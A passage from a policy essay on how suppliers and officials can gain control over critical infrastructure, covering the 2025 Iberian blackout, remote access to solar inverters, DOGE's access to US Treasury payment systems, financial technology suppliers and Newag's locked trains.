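In March 2026, a panel of 49 experts published its findings, which ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, summarised in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The panel found no single cause, but the main problem was voltage, which is a little like pressure in a water pipe. Grids hold voltage steady partly by absorbing or supplying reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. If too little equipment absorbs it, voltage rises.

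In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Iberian grid twice began to swing. Control-room staff in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also pushed voltage up. Soon after 12:32 some wind and solar plants cut their output. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less and voltage rose further.

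At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in the following two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage and triggered more relays. By 12:33:21 the ordinary lines to France had disconnected, and three seconds later the whole system was down. Automatic cuts in demand worked as designed but could not help, because they were meant for a shortage of power and the problem was excess voltage.

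Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but at 12:32 staff had connected only about 58% of their capacity. Staff had to decide on each switch and make it by hand, and they didn't connect the rest in time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page report, adds that some power plants had relays set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The people who chose those settings probably influenced the outcome more than anyone on duty in the control room.

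The panel had some stake in the findings, since its members included grid operators, among them Spain's. But experts from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, led the panel, and regulators from a dozen countries took part. The panel also criticised almost everyone involved, including the control room, the power plants and the people who wrote the rules.

The panel recommends that grid operators automate the switching of shunt reactors. A simple controller that reacts to voltage can do this without AI. But automation takes another decision away from people because they can't react fast enough, and the same reasoning will apply whenever someone offers a learning system that reacts better than a simple controller. The choice will then be between two kinds of automatic control, since no person could act in time.

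### How the state kept going

Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. According to ENTSO-E (2025), power came in from France at 12:44 and from Morocco at 13:04, while Spanish hydroelectric stations began to restart on their own. Portugal's two self-starting stations failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22, and Spain's at around 04:00. Several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Cantabria, also failed to restart on their own and had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephone failures at power plants and local distribution companies contributed to the delay, though the grid operators' own lines kept working.

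The Spanish government kept governing during the blackout. La Moncloa's official statement that day, *Pedro Sánchez* (2025), describes a meeting of the National Security Council, extra police on the streets and hospitals running on generators. Three regions initially asked Madrid to take charge of their emergency response. Murcia Today's *Spain blackout* reports that eight regions eventually did so, and that there was very little looting. In Murcia, the central government's delegate took command and a military emergency unit came from Valencia to help, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025).

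The statement was meant to keep people calm, and it made things sound better than they were by describing hospitals as working well and payments as working normally. Pinedo, Demony and Latona of Reuters found that hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia had suspended routine work and many shops could take only cash. Trains stopped across the country. According to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, an encyclopedia entry, at least seven people died in Spain, and the Defence Ministry still had power cuts the next day. An employers' federation estimated the loss at €1.6 billion.

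Sixteen hours is too short to show what a state can endure. Many backup generators run out of fuel after a day or two, and people may lose patience too. The 2021 Texas power cuts were a harsher test, since some homes had no electricity for days and more than 200 people died. The state government survived that too, and most public services elsewhere in the US kept power and could send help.

Nobody used the Iberian blackout to demand anything, so we can't tell from it whether an operator could extract a concession. The people who ran the grid wanted to restore power, and it took them sixteen hours. If they had caused the blackout on purpose and refused to restart the grid, the government would have needed other people who knew which hydroelectric station to start and which line to energise next, and restoring power would have taken much longer.

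### Solar inverters and their manufacturers

Investigators had trouble finding out what small solar installations did during the blackout, because grid operators could not monitor most of them. Some of the evidence came from companies that make inverters, the devices that convert a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. Many inverters send data to the manufacturer over the internet, so the manufacturers had information about the Spanish grid that its control room lacked. Many also accept software updates from the manufacturer.

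Some manufacturers can also give commands. In November 2024 a number of inverters in the United States from Deye, a Chinese company, stopped working and showed an error message. Deye also supplies hardware and software to Sol-Ark, an American brand. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected owners cheaper replacements. Deye told heise online, for its article *Photovoltaics*, that only a few units, all in the United States, had shown the message, and that it had not controlled them remotely.

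The most likely explanation seems to be a commercial dispute over who may sell Deye's products in America, and there is no sign that anyone meant to harm the grid. It is less clear whether Deye sent a command at the time or had built in a check that disabled unauthorised units automatically. Either way, the manufacturer's software controlled whether owners' equipment worked, and according to BornCity only units with no internet connection were safe.

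In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* points out that Reuters' sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many products were affected, so outsiders cannot judge how common the devices were or whether they had an innocent purpose. The warning about Chinese inverters hardly depends on these devices, though, because manufacturers openly offer remote access as a feature.

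### Three gigawatts against eighty

The effect one manufacturer could have on Europe's grid depends partly on how much power it can reach compared with the reserve that grid operators keep. A 2017 EU regulation requires operators in continental Europe to keep enough fast reserve for a sudden loss of 3 GW. In 2023 two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same moment, removing 2.66 GW, and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, far above the level at which districts lose power.

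*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the solar industry association SolarPower Europe, estimates how many inverters each company shipped to Europe from 2015 to 2023. DNV assumes that a manufacturer can control or update 70% of them. The table also assumes that the panels are producing half their maximum, as they might around noon on a fairly bright day.

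| Manufacturer | Home country | Shipped (GW) | Within reach (GW) | Output within reach (GW) | Multiple of 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 13.3 |
| Sungrow | China | 54 | 37.8 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| SMA | Germany | 30 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| GoodWe | China | 17 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
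| Growatt | China | 13 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |

The DNV report says that seven manufacturers can each reach more than 10 GW, but its shipment figures show only six above that level, with Growatt just short. The difference hardly matters because Huawei's share is so large. Even if Huawei could reach only a tenth of the capacity it shipped, half of that tenth would be 5.7 GW.

The comparison is rough. Some shipped inverters have broken down or never gone online, and others are in countries such as Britain whose grids do not share continental Europe's frequency. At night the inverters have no solar output to cut off. A loss of more than 3 GW would first trigger automatic cuts in demand, not an immediate collapse of the grid. But a smaller loss can be dangerous in the wrong place. Spain's grid lost synchronisation with neighbouring grids after losing about 2.5 GW. DNV also ran simulations and concluded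 that large-scale manipulation could cause critical disturbances, but it withheld the details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check them.

A manufacturer that used this reach could reduce solar output, but it could not choose which hospital or ministry got the remaining electricity. It would also destroy its business in Europe. But if the company were Chinese, its government might make the decision, and that government may care less about the company's sales. A threat from Beijing during a war or blockade would therefore be more credible than one from Huawei in a contract dispute.

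Europe also has a defence that Ukraine lacks with Starlink, because the equipment is on European roofs and keeps producing power without its manufacturer. If owners cut the connection in time, the manufacturer can no longer reach the equipment remotely, though the owners lose monitoring and updates. A solar farm's staff might disconnect its inverters in an afternoon. Disconnecting those in millions of homes would be harder, since many households do not know what make of inverter they have.

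### Limits in Lithuania, the EU and the United States

On 12 November 2024 Lithuania's parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to block Chinese companies' remote access to solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts, according to LRT (2024). The ban took effect in May 2025, and existing plants had another year to comply. ESMC, a lobby group for European solar manufacturers, explains in *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China* that the law covers companies from any country that Lithuania's security strategy lists as a threat. These companies must not be able to change a plant's output or turn it on or off.

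The law lets Lithuanians keep their Chinese inverters and removes only the manufacturer's control over them, so it is much cheaper than replacing the equipment. But most household systems fall below the law's 100-kilowatt threshold. Regulators have usually left small systems alone because a single one is harmless, but together they make up a large part of what a manufacturer can reach. China goes further and allows no remote control of devices on its own grid, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks?*.

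In April 2026 the European Commission instead adopted guidance that bars EU funding for projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers. The guidance needed no new law because it relies on existing financial rules, and it also covers loans from the European Investment Bank (Euronews, 2026). The limits have applied to grid-connected projects since November 2026 and will apply to off-grid projects from April 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

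Reuters journalists Abnett, Twidale and Chestney report in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* that the ban could affect more than a fifth of new solar capacity. That would leave most new capacity, and the inverters already installed, unaffected. Companies told Lefkowitz and Abnett, for *EU curbs on Chinese components risk halting renewables rollout in poorer countries*, that projects in those countries might stop altogether because they depend on public money. These companies have an interest in cheap equipment, but China supplies about 70% of Europe's inverters, so finding other suppliers will probably take years.

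The United States banned new models of foreign-produced inverters. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), which regulates communications equipment, added these inverters to a list of products that generally cannot get the approval they need for sale. In August it narrowed the ban to inverters designed to work alongside the public grid (Steptoe, *FCC substantially revises Covered List restrictions on foreign-produced power inverters*). *It Happened*, an analysis by the law firm Stoel Rives, notes that manufacturers can earn an exemption by committing to produce in America, which does not by itself make an inverter more secure.

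The FCC's listing would also have restricted updates to inverters already in use, but the agency waived that restriction for software updates the same day. Software updates can fix known security holes, but they also let the manufacturer change how the equipment behaves. A government that runs an AI model on its own computers faces the same trade-off every time the developer offers a new version, and has more difficulty checking what has changed, because a model has no list of instructions for an inspector to read.

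AI may also give other companies the kind of reach that inverter manufacturers have. Firms already pool home batteries, car chargers and solar panels and run them as one power station. If an AI system decided when all of them charged and discharged, its developer could affect several gigawatts with an update, without having made any of the equipment. Lithuania's law would stop a Chinese developer, but not an American one, from doing this at the country's larger solar farms.

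## Finance: the US Treasury payment system in 2025 and shared technology suppliers

Payment systems allow much more precise targeting than solar inverters do, because every payment names a recipient and an amount. Whoever controls a payment system can stop one woman's pension while still paying her neighbour's. The US government makes most of its payments through a single office, and in January 2025 political appointees tried to use it to hold back foreign aid.

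### From an agency to a bank account

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury, made nearly 1.3 billion payments for more than 250 federal bodies in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). These payments, which included pensions, tax refunds and grants to states, totaled over $6 trillion and made up more than 88% of all federal payments.

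Robinson (2025), in *Affidavit of Vona Robinson*, describes most of the route in a sworn statement as the bureau's head of disbursement. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, adds the last step. A typical domestic payment goes like this:

1. The agency that runs a programme works out whom it owes and sends a file of payments to the bureau's main system, the Payment Automation Manager. The file arrives in a "landing zone".
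2. Software checks the file and sends the agency a report of payments that look mistaken or fraudulent, for example because the recipient has died.
3. In a separate program, the Secure Payment System, one agency employee enters the payments and another, the certifying officer, approves them.
4. The bureau checks the form and the arithmetic, and deducts certain debts that the recipient owes the government.
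5. The bureau sends the instructions to the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which moves the money.

The law divides responsibility for payments between the agency and the Treasury. CBPP's *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*, an explainer from a left-leaning think tank, says the agency's certifying officer is responsible for whether a payment is legal, and the Treasury must then make it. The bureau may not change the amount except to deduct debts. The explainer's author worked in President Biden's budget office and opposed what happened in 2025, but a 1990 court ruling he quotes describes the same division.

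This arrangement makes it much harder to send money to a new recipient than to hold back a payment. Paying a friend would require both an agency to certify the payment and the Treasury to send it, but someone who controlled either step could hold a payment up.

The controls have gaps. Before officials can certify payments, their agency has to appoint them on a form that the bureau checks. The Treasury Office of Inspector General tested 66 of these forms and found that the bureau had accepted 31 that were incomplete, some without the appointee's signature. In two months, software also let through more than 560,000 payments, totaling about $23 billion, with plainly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as nine identical digits. Nearly all were from the tax authority, and many may have been correct, but nobody could check whether the recipients owed debts.

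The payment route relies on conventional software and human approval. AI has a peripheral role. For example, the Treasury said in 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in a year.

### Policy without a new law

Even if Congress has created a programme and voted money for it, the programme stops if the payments stop, because a clinic, for example, can no longer pay its nurses. American law generally forbids impoundment, which is when a president withholds money that Congress has told him to spend. But a court case over withheld money may take months, and a small charity may run out of cash before it ends.

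An official who controls the payment system can also choose which payments to block. CBPP gives the example of a state government in a dispute with the president over immigration. Someone at the Treasury could withhold the state's federal money for health care and roads without the cooperation of the separate agencies that provide it. The threat alone might persuade the state to give in. Private groups would be even easier targets. On 2 February 2025, after a retired general posted a list of Lutheran organisations that received federal money, Elon Musk replied that his team was "rapidly shutting down these illegal payments".

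A person who could edit payment amounts or account numbers would have more power than one who could only hold back payments, because they could reward people as well as punish them. This is why it matters so much whether someone can write to a payment database or only read it.

### What the DOGE team asked for

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025. Despite its name, it was a White House unit, with teams inside government departments. Musk was its public leader. On the same day, Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid.

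The Treasury team had two members, Tom Krause and Marko Elez. Krause, the chief executive of Cloud Software Group, became an unpaid Treasury adviser and kept his company job. Elez, a software engineer who had worked at Musk's SpaceX and X, received a temporary political appointment. *Opinion and Order* (Vargas, 2025), the judge's ruling in a case brought by 19 states, describes both roles in detail.

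On 24 January the Treasury secretary's chief of staff, Daniel Katz, emailed David Lebryk, a career official who was then acting secretary. Katz asked for a pause in payment files from a health division of USAID, the foreign aid agency. *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system to shut down*, a CNN report by Polantz and Mattingly, describes the exchange based on a single source who knew of the emails. Lebryk replied that he did not think the Treasury had legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified. He suggested that the State Department, which oversaw USAID, withdraw the payments itself. Krause answered that Lebryk might face legal liability for refusing. Lebryk left the government the following week, after more than 35 years at the Treasury.

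The Treasury's leadership then approved something closer to Lebryk's suggestion. From 26 January the bureau was to look for USAID files in the landing zone, before certification, and flag them for the State Department. According to Robinson, none had arrived by the next day, when the State Department decided to intercept the files itself before they reached the bureau. On 31 January the bureau began looking for files with four other account codes, one for the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a development agency, and three for refugee programmes. Staff copied the matching files for the State Department to read, and Elez later helped automate the search.

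By 11 February, when Robinson signed her statement, this process had affected five payment requests. Four files of refugee aid waited for some hours on 7 February until the State Department said it had no authority over them, and the bureau paid them the same day. The fifth came from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, whose own certifying official asked the bureau not to process it. (The judge's opinion, citing Robinson, attributes that request to the State Department, but she explicitly says it did not come from there.) Robinson knew of no certified payment that the bureau had failed to make because of DOGE's work.

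Foreign aid was cut off anyway. The State Department and USAID could stop sending or certifying payment files without using the Treasury's computers. Authority over the agencies was a simpler way to change who was paid than access to the payment system.

### Reading, writing and one mistake

Krause had "over the shoulder" access, which meant that he could ask staff to show him data but could not log in himself. Elez had his own account. GAO calls him only "employee B", but GovExec (2026) matched the details to him. GAO lists what he could reach:

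| System | Purpose | Elez's access |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Automation Manager | Checks and processes most payments | Read the data and a copy of the source code |
| Secure Payment System | Receives agencies' certifications | Read the data and a copy of the source code; his account could also change data from 31 January to 1 February |
| Central Accounting Reporting System | Records payments for the accounts | Read data without personal details |
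| Automated Standard Application for Payments | Lets grant recipients withdraw money | Read a copy of the source code |

He could edit his copies of the code but could not install them on the live systems, according to a sworn statement by the bureau's technology chief (Gioeli, 2025, *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*).

Granting permission to change data in the Secure Payment System was a serious mistake because it covered payment amounts. The request had switched between read-only and write access several times, and the last version before approval was for write access. Gioeli told the court that staff discovered the error on 6 February, a day after Elez had used the system under supervision. According to both audits, staff corrected it on 1 February, before he first logged in. The audits' date is probably right, since they came more than a year later and drew on account records. Investigators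 found no sign that he changed anything.

He did break a data rule on 30 January, when he emailed two DOGE staff at another agency an unencrypted spreadsheet with the names of more than 350 people and the amounts USAID had paid them. The bureau found out only when it examined his laptop after he resigned on 6 February. He had also never signed the bureau's security rules or finished its security training. GAO concluded that the bureau had fully applied five of 14 relevant safeguards.

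The Treasury Office of Inspector General was less critical than GAO, judging the controls generally adequate and finding no evidence of fraud. It did find improper payments, including nearly $300,000 that one agency had sent abroad twice. The two assessments are compatible because the inspector general reviewed the system as a whole, while GAO examined how well the bureau had supervised one unusual user.

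### What the courts restricted

On 6 February a judge in Washington limited DOGE's read-only access to Krause and Elez, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two days later a New York judge issued an emergency order barring all political appointees from access, which the court soon relaxed for the secretary and other senior officials. On 21 February Judge Jeannette Vargas replaced the emergency order with an injunction that kept the DOGE team away from personal and financial data.

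The states had also asked Vargas to forbid the Treasury from building any process, manual or automated, to pause payments for policy reasons. She refused, reasoning that the harm the states had shown was that unauthorised people might see their bank details, and that a ban on pausing payments went far beyond that. Her order therefore protected the data but did not settle the more important question of whether the Treasury may hold back a payment because the president dislikes its purpose.

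Other courts dealt with parts of that question. A Rhode Island court had issued an order against a wider spending freeze, and by 10 February the bureau had excluded the payments covered by that order from the State Department's review. The judge was able to change what the payment system did within days, without technical access to it, because the staff obeyed the order.

The court loosened the New York injunction as the Treasury trained and vetted more people. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, it allowed one new DOGE member access in April 2025, and in May extended this to others who met the same conditions. The government appealed in July. In March 2026, Underwood, Murdukhayeva and colleagues argued for the states in *Brief for State Appellees* that the appeal no longer mattered because DOGE had disbanded by November 2025.

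The states' first complaint cited press reports that DOGE was feeding federal data into a privately owned AI system. The government submitted evidence against this, and the judge noted that the evidence had changed the record considerably. Elez helped automate the search for account codes, which did not require AI.

### Government posts, private careers

Krause and Elez held government posts, and the Treasury's leadership approved their work. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a private company could take over a payment system from outside. It is better evidence about the danger Davidson and his co-authors see in heads of state, who need only obedient staff.

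Lebryk's refusal is the clearest example. He blocked the original request for a few days, and a narrower one replaced it. But on 13 February Krause took over the duties of fiscal assistant secretary, Lebryk's post before he became acting secretary. That post oversees the bureau, and career officials had held it for decades. A refusal protects a system only while the job is held by the person who refused or by a successor who also refuses.

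Krause's position blurred the line between public and private because he supervised the system that pays the government's contractors while running one of the world's largest private software companies. But his power came from his appointment, which the president could end in a day. The government would find it much harder to remove a company that owned the only working copy of the system.

### What BlackRock's Aladdin decides

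People who argue that private software governs finance often cite Aladdin, a system owned by the American investment company BlackRock. Pension funds, insurers and rival investment companies rent it to track what they own. Henderson and Walker (2020), in the Financial Times article *BlackRock's black box*, counted $21.6 trillion in assets on the platform from only a third of its 240 clients.

BlackRock's Aladdin software records a client's investments, estimates how much they would lose if, for example, interest rates rose by one point, and checks each order against the client's own limits. It also helps send orders and settle trades. A pension fund's managers still decide what to buy, and BlackRock cannot use the software to spend the fund's money. Most of Aladdin's calculations use conventional statistics, although BlackRock has added an AI assistant that answers questions about a portfolio.

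The figure of $21.6 trillion is therefore a poor measure of BlackRock's power. BlackRock does not control the decisions of every fund that uses Aladdin, but a bias in Aladdin's models could influence many of them at once. If the models rated one country's bonds as riskier, many funds would see the same rating on the same morning, and some would sell. The country might then have to pay more to borrow. A deliberate distortion would be risky for BlackRock, because large funds have analysts who would question a strange result and could compare it with other models, but an honest error that looked plausible might last longer.

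BlackRock could also stop the service. A fund that relied on it would still own its investments but would have trouble seeing its risks and trading in large volumes. Moving a large fund to another system can take a year or more.

### When the state acts through markets

The political economist Benjamin Braun describes a less visible kind of influence in *Central banking and the infrastructural power of finance* (2020). He starts from Mann's idea of infrastructural power and asks what happens when the state relies on private markets to carry out its policy.

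A central bank influences how much businesses borrow by changing the terms on which it lends to banks or trades with them, and it relies on markets to pass the change on. One such market is repo, in which a bank borrows cash for a short time and hands over bonds as security. If repo works badly, so does monetary policy, so the central bank has an interest in keeping the market healthy. It may defend the market against other parts of the state, which benefits the firms in it without their having to threaten anyone.

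Braun's main case is the European Central Bank. When the European Commission proposed a tax on financial transactions, the central bank shared the industry's worry about how the tax would affect repo. It also campaigned to revive securitisation, the packaging of loans into bonds, which had a bad reputation after the 2008 crisis. It argued for lighter rules on the safer kinds.

In Lindblom's account, governments court business because firms might stop investing. In Braun's, officials come to want what the firms want because their own policy tools depend on it. Braun's argument is hard to test because agreement between officials and firms does not show who influenced whom. The European Central Bank agreed with the banks on reviving securitisation, but it had its own reasons, such as getting credit to small companies. Conflicts are more informative, and the banks have lost some. After 2008,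 regulators made them hold much more capital despite years of lobbying.

The Federal Reserve's use of BlackRock in 2020 also suggests limits to a supplier's control. The Fed hired the company to buy corporate bonds and funds during the pandemic, including funds that BlackRock managed. But BlackRock had to follow the Fed's rules on what to buy, and it gave back its fees on its own funds. The Fed sold the whole portfolio, about $14 billion, in 2021.

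Braun's mechanism would fit an AI supplier well. If a tax office collected revenue through one company's models, the finance ministry would have a reason to oppose any rule that might weaken that company. It might do so sincerely, and the company might never need to ask for its help. Braun studied markets with many competing firms, whereas here only one company would benefit.

### The AWS outage and Europe's list of critical suppliers

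Banks share technology suppliers that few of their customers have heard of. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud host, stopped apps and websites around the world. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain could not reach their accounts. The British tax authority's website and the American payment app Venmo also had problems.

The fault began in northern Virginia. According to Amazon, two copies of an automated program were updating the internet addresses of a database service. One ran late and applied an old list of addresses just as the other was deleting old lists. This left the service with no address, and engineers had to repair the error by hand because the programs could not. They restored the database in under three hours, but other services that relied on it were not restored until the afternoon, nearly 15 hours after the fault began. The automated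 program did not use AI.

AWS could not have used this kind of failure to choose whose tax refund arrived. It hosts the computers, so to alter payments it would have to get into each customer's programs and data, which customers often encrypt. It could more easily cut off a whole bank. A bank that ran only on AWS would then need months to move, because its programs rely on Amazon's own databases and tools.

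The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses the risk of relying on outside technology suppliers. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, report serious failures, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. European supervisors can also name suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

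On 18 November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector. The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data companies Bloomberg and LSEG, and European firms such as SAP, Orange and Deutsche Telekom. About half belong to American groups, which the US government can order to stop serving a customer, as it sometimes does through sanctions. BlackRock, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although banks can rent AI models through the big cloud companies that are.

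Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and demand documents. If it refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They can only recommend changes to how it runs its service, and it may decline if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier. But an order to leave AWS might do more damage than the fault that prompted it, so they will be slow to give one, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. DORA's requirement that banks plan an exit may be more useful than the fines, if banks rehearse the plans.

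Britain had a similar regime but had not named any critical suppliers when AWS failed. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that it still had not named any, and urged the government to name AI and cloud companies.

### Banks that use the same AI models

Financial regulators worry that shared AI suppliers could cause many firms to lose a service at once or make the same mistake. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, focused mainly on the loss of service in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). It warned that generative AI relies on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and trained models, and found that most authorities were only beginning to monitor this and lacked good data.

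The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that if banks use the same model or the same training data, they may misjudge risk in the same way and take similar positions, which could make a market fall faster. It also noted that the failure of a shared supplier would be worse if firms could not switch quickly to another.

The best figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. Three quarters of the firms used AI. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, compared with 73% for the top three cloud suppliers, so the market for models was less concentrated than the market for cloud computing. Only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and the use of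 AI agents has grown a great deal since.

Losing an AI model would disrupt most banks today less than losing a cloud host, because staff could return to older methods or try a rival model. A bad update could matter more than losing the model. If several large banks used the same model to assess business loans, and a new version became slightly more cautious about farms, farmers would find credit harder to get from all of them at once, much as if the government had changed its farm policy. The developer might not have intended the change or even know about it. Each bank would see a modest change in its own figures, and only a regulator with data from all of them could easily spot the pattern.

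### A full stop and a selective hold

The Treasury pays out more than $16 billion on an average day. If someone stopped all of it, the whole country would know by the evening, and the government would use the police, the courts and the central bank to restart payments. Holding back one payment in a thousand would affect about 1.3 million payments a year, worth perhaps $6 billion, but most of the people affected would suspect a clerical error and call a help line.

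Stopping a payment system completely is useful mainly as a threat, whereas holding back selected payments carries out a policy immediately and works better if nobody notices. Unlike a complete stoppage, holding back selected payments requires detailed access to the payment data. The system's operator has that access, but a cloud host or an electricity company usually doesn't.

AI would make selective holds easier. The 2025 search could match only four account codes, and State Department officials had to read the files it found. A language model could read the stated purpose of every grant and flag any that conflicted with an instruction written in plain English. The person who wrote the instruction would direct the system, but a contractor who supplied the model could also direct it by altering the model.

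Agencies could catch some of this without understanding the model by comparing the payments they certified with the payments the Federal Reserve made. But the comparison would miss payments that an agency chose not to certify because the software had flagged them as suspicious. Agencies see those flags before they certify anything, and a busy office may simply accept them.

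## Transport: Polish trains, connected buses, grounded flights and driverless cars

A railway or bus company can depend on its suppliers, as a bank that rents computing from Amazon does, even though it usually owns its vehicles and keeps them in its own depots. A modern train's software can stop it from moving, and often only the manufacturer can change that software. In 2022 a Polish railway found that it could not start trains it had owned for five years.

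### Trains that would not start

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the Lower Silesia region's railway. In 2021 the railway invited bids for the major overhaul that such trains need after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won with a cheaper offer than Newag's. In spring 2022, trains that SPS had overhauled would not move. More than half of them were soon out of service, RAILTARGET reports, and the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements.

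SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They got the trains running after two months of analysis, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*. They found that the control software immobilised a train under certain conditions. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) describes two of the checks involved. The software counted the days a train had stood idle, and an overhaul would naturally add to that count. It also compared the train's GPS position with the locations of independent workshops. Sergiusz Bazański, one of the three researchers, wrote in December 2023 that pressing a combination of controls in the cab, which no manual mentioned, would unlock a train.

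None of this took AI, or even an internet connection. Whoever wrote the conditions had decided years in advance when the trains would stop.

iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reports that another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, got round a lock by unplugging the GPS receiver. In *We've not been trained for this*, the summary of a later conference talk, Dragon Sector members say that other train operators told Polish parliamentarians they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes. A railway will pay that much if each idle day costs it thousands and nobody else can do the job.

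In its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish railways safe?"), Newag denies ever installing anything meant to break trains or keep competitors from servicing them. It argues that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns hurt its reputation. It also says that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, that SPS never asked for one, and that hacking a train's controls endangers passengers.

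The licence may matter in a copyright case, but it does not explain why a train's software would include the location of a competitor's workshop. Newag also suggests that the hackers' interference could have caused anomalies. However, the trains had stopped before SPS hired the hackers, and Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that Newag accepts in its own lawsuit that they installed no modified software. The locks look deliberate, but it is less clear who ordered them.

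### Three sets of proceedings

Dragon Sector took its findings to the Polish authorities in 2022, according to Gizmodo, more than a year before the public heard of them. Acting national prosecutor Bilewicz (2024) told parliament that prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether someone misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. The possible offences include fraud. A year later, deputy justice minister Myrcha (2025) wrote that one of the investigation's main aims was to find out who had introduced the locking mechanisms, but that prosecutors had not yet obtained the expert opinion they planned. The latest official statement appears to be from May 2025, when the Polish Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) said the Kraków prosecutors' office was still handling the case.

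UOKiK, the competition authority, opened an inquiry into Newag's practices and does not seem to have announced a result. Newag says the authority had turned down a complaint from SPS in 2022 because it considered the matter a contractual dispute.

Newag has sued SPS and the three researchers personally. It is claiming more than 6.4 million złoty (about $1.7 million) in Warsaw for breach of copyright and unfair competition, and another 5.1 million in Gdańsk, partly for damage to its reputation. The Warsaw court held its first hearing in August 2024, and both suits were still open when Spider's Web wrote about them in March 2026. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the downtime, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024).

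Public customers have kept buying from Newag since the scandal broke. Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026) reports that the Lesser Poland region ordered seven more Impuls trains in January 2026 for 382.6 million złoty. The region placed the order under an agreement it had signed nine months after the scandal broke.

### Chinese buses in a Norwegian mountain

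In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county, took two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them, and tested what their manufacturers could do remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could use the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to reach the system controlling the bus's battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The cameras had no internet connection, so Yutong could not watch passengers. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. ScandAsia reports that Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused the access.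 About 850 Yutong buses were running in Norway at the time, according to EVMagz.

Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's claim that it updates a bus only with the operator's approval, and that updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. This is hard to reconcile with a connection to the battery and power system. The approval requirement may also be only a company policy, and Ruter had good reason to want a technical barrier against unapproved updates.

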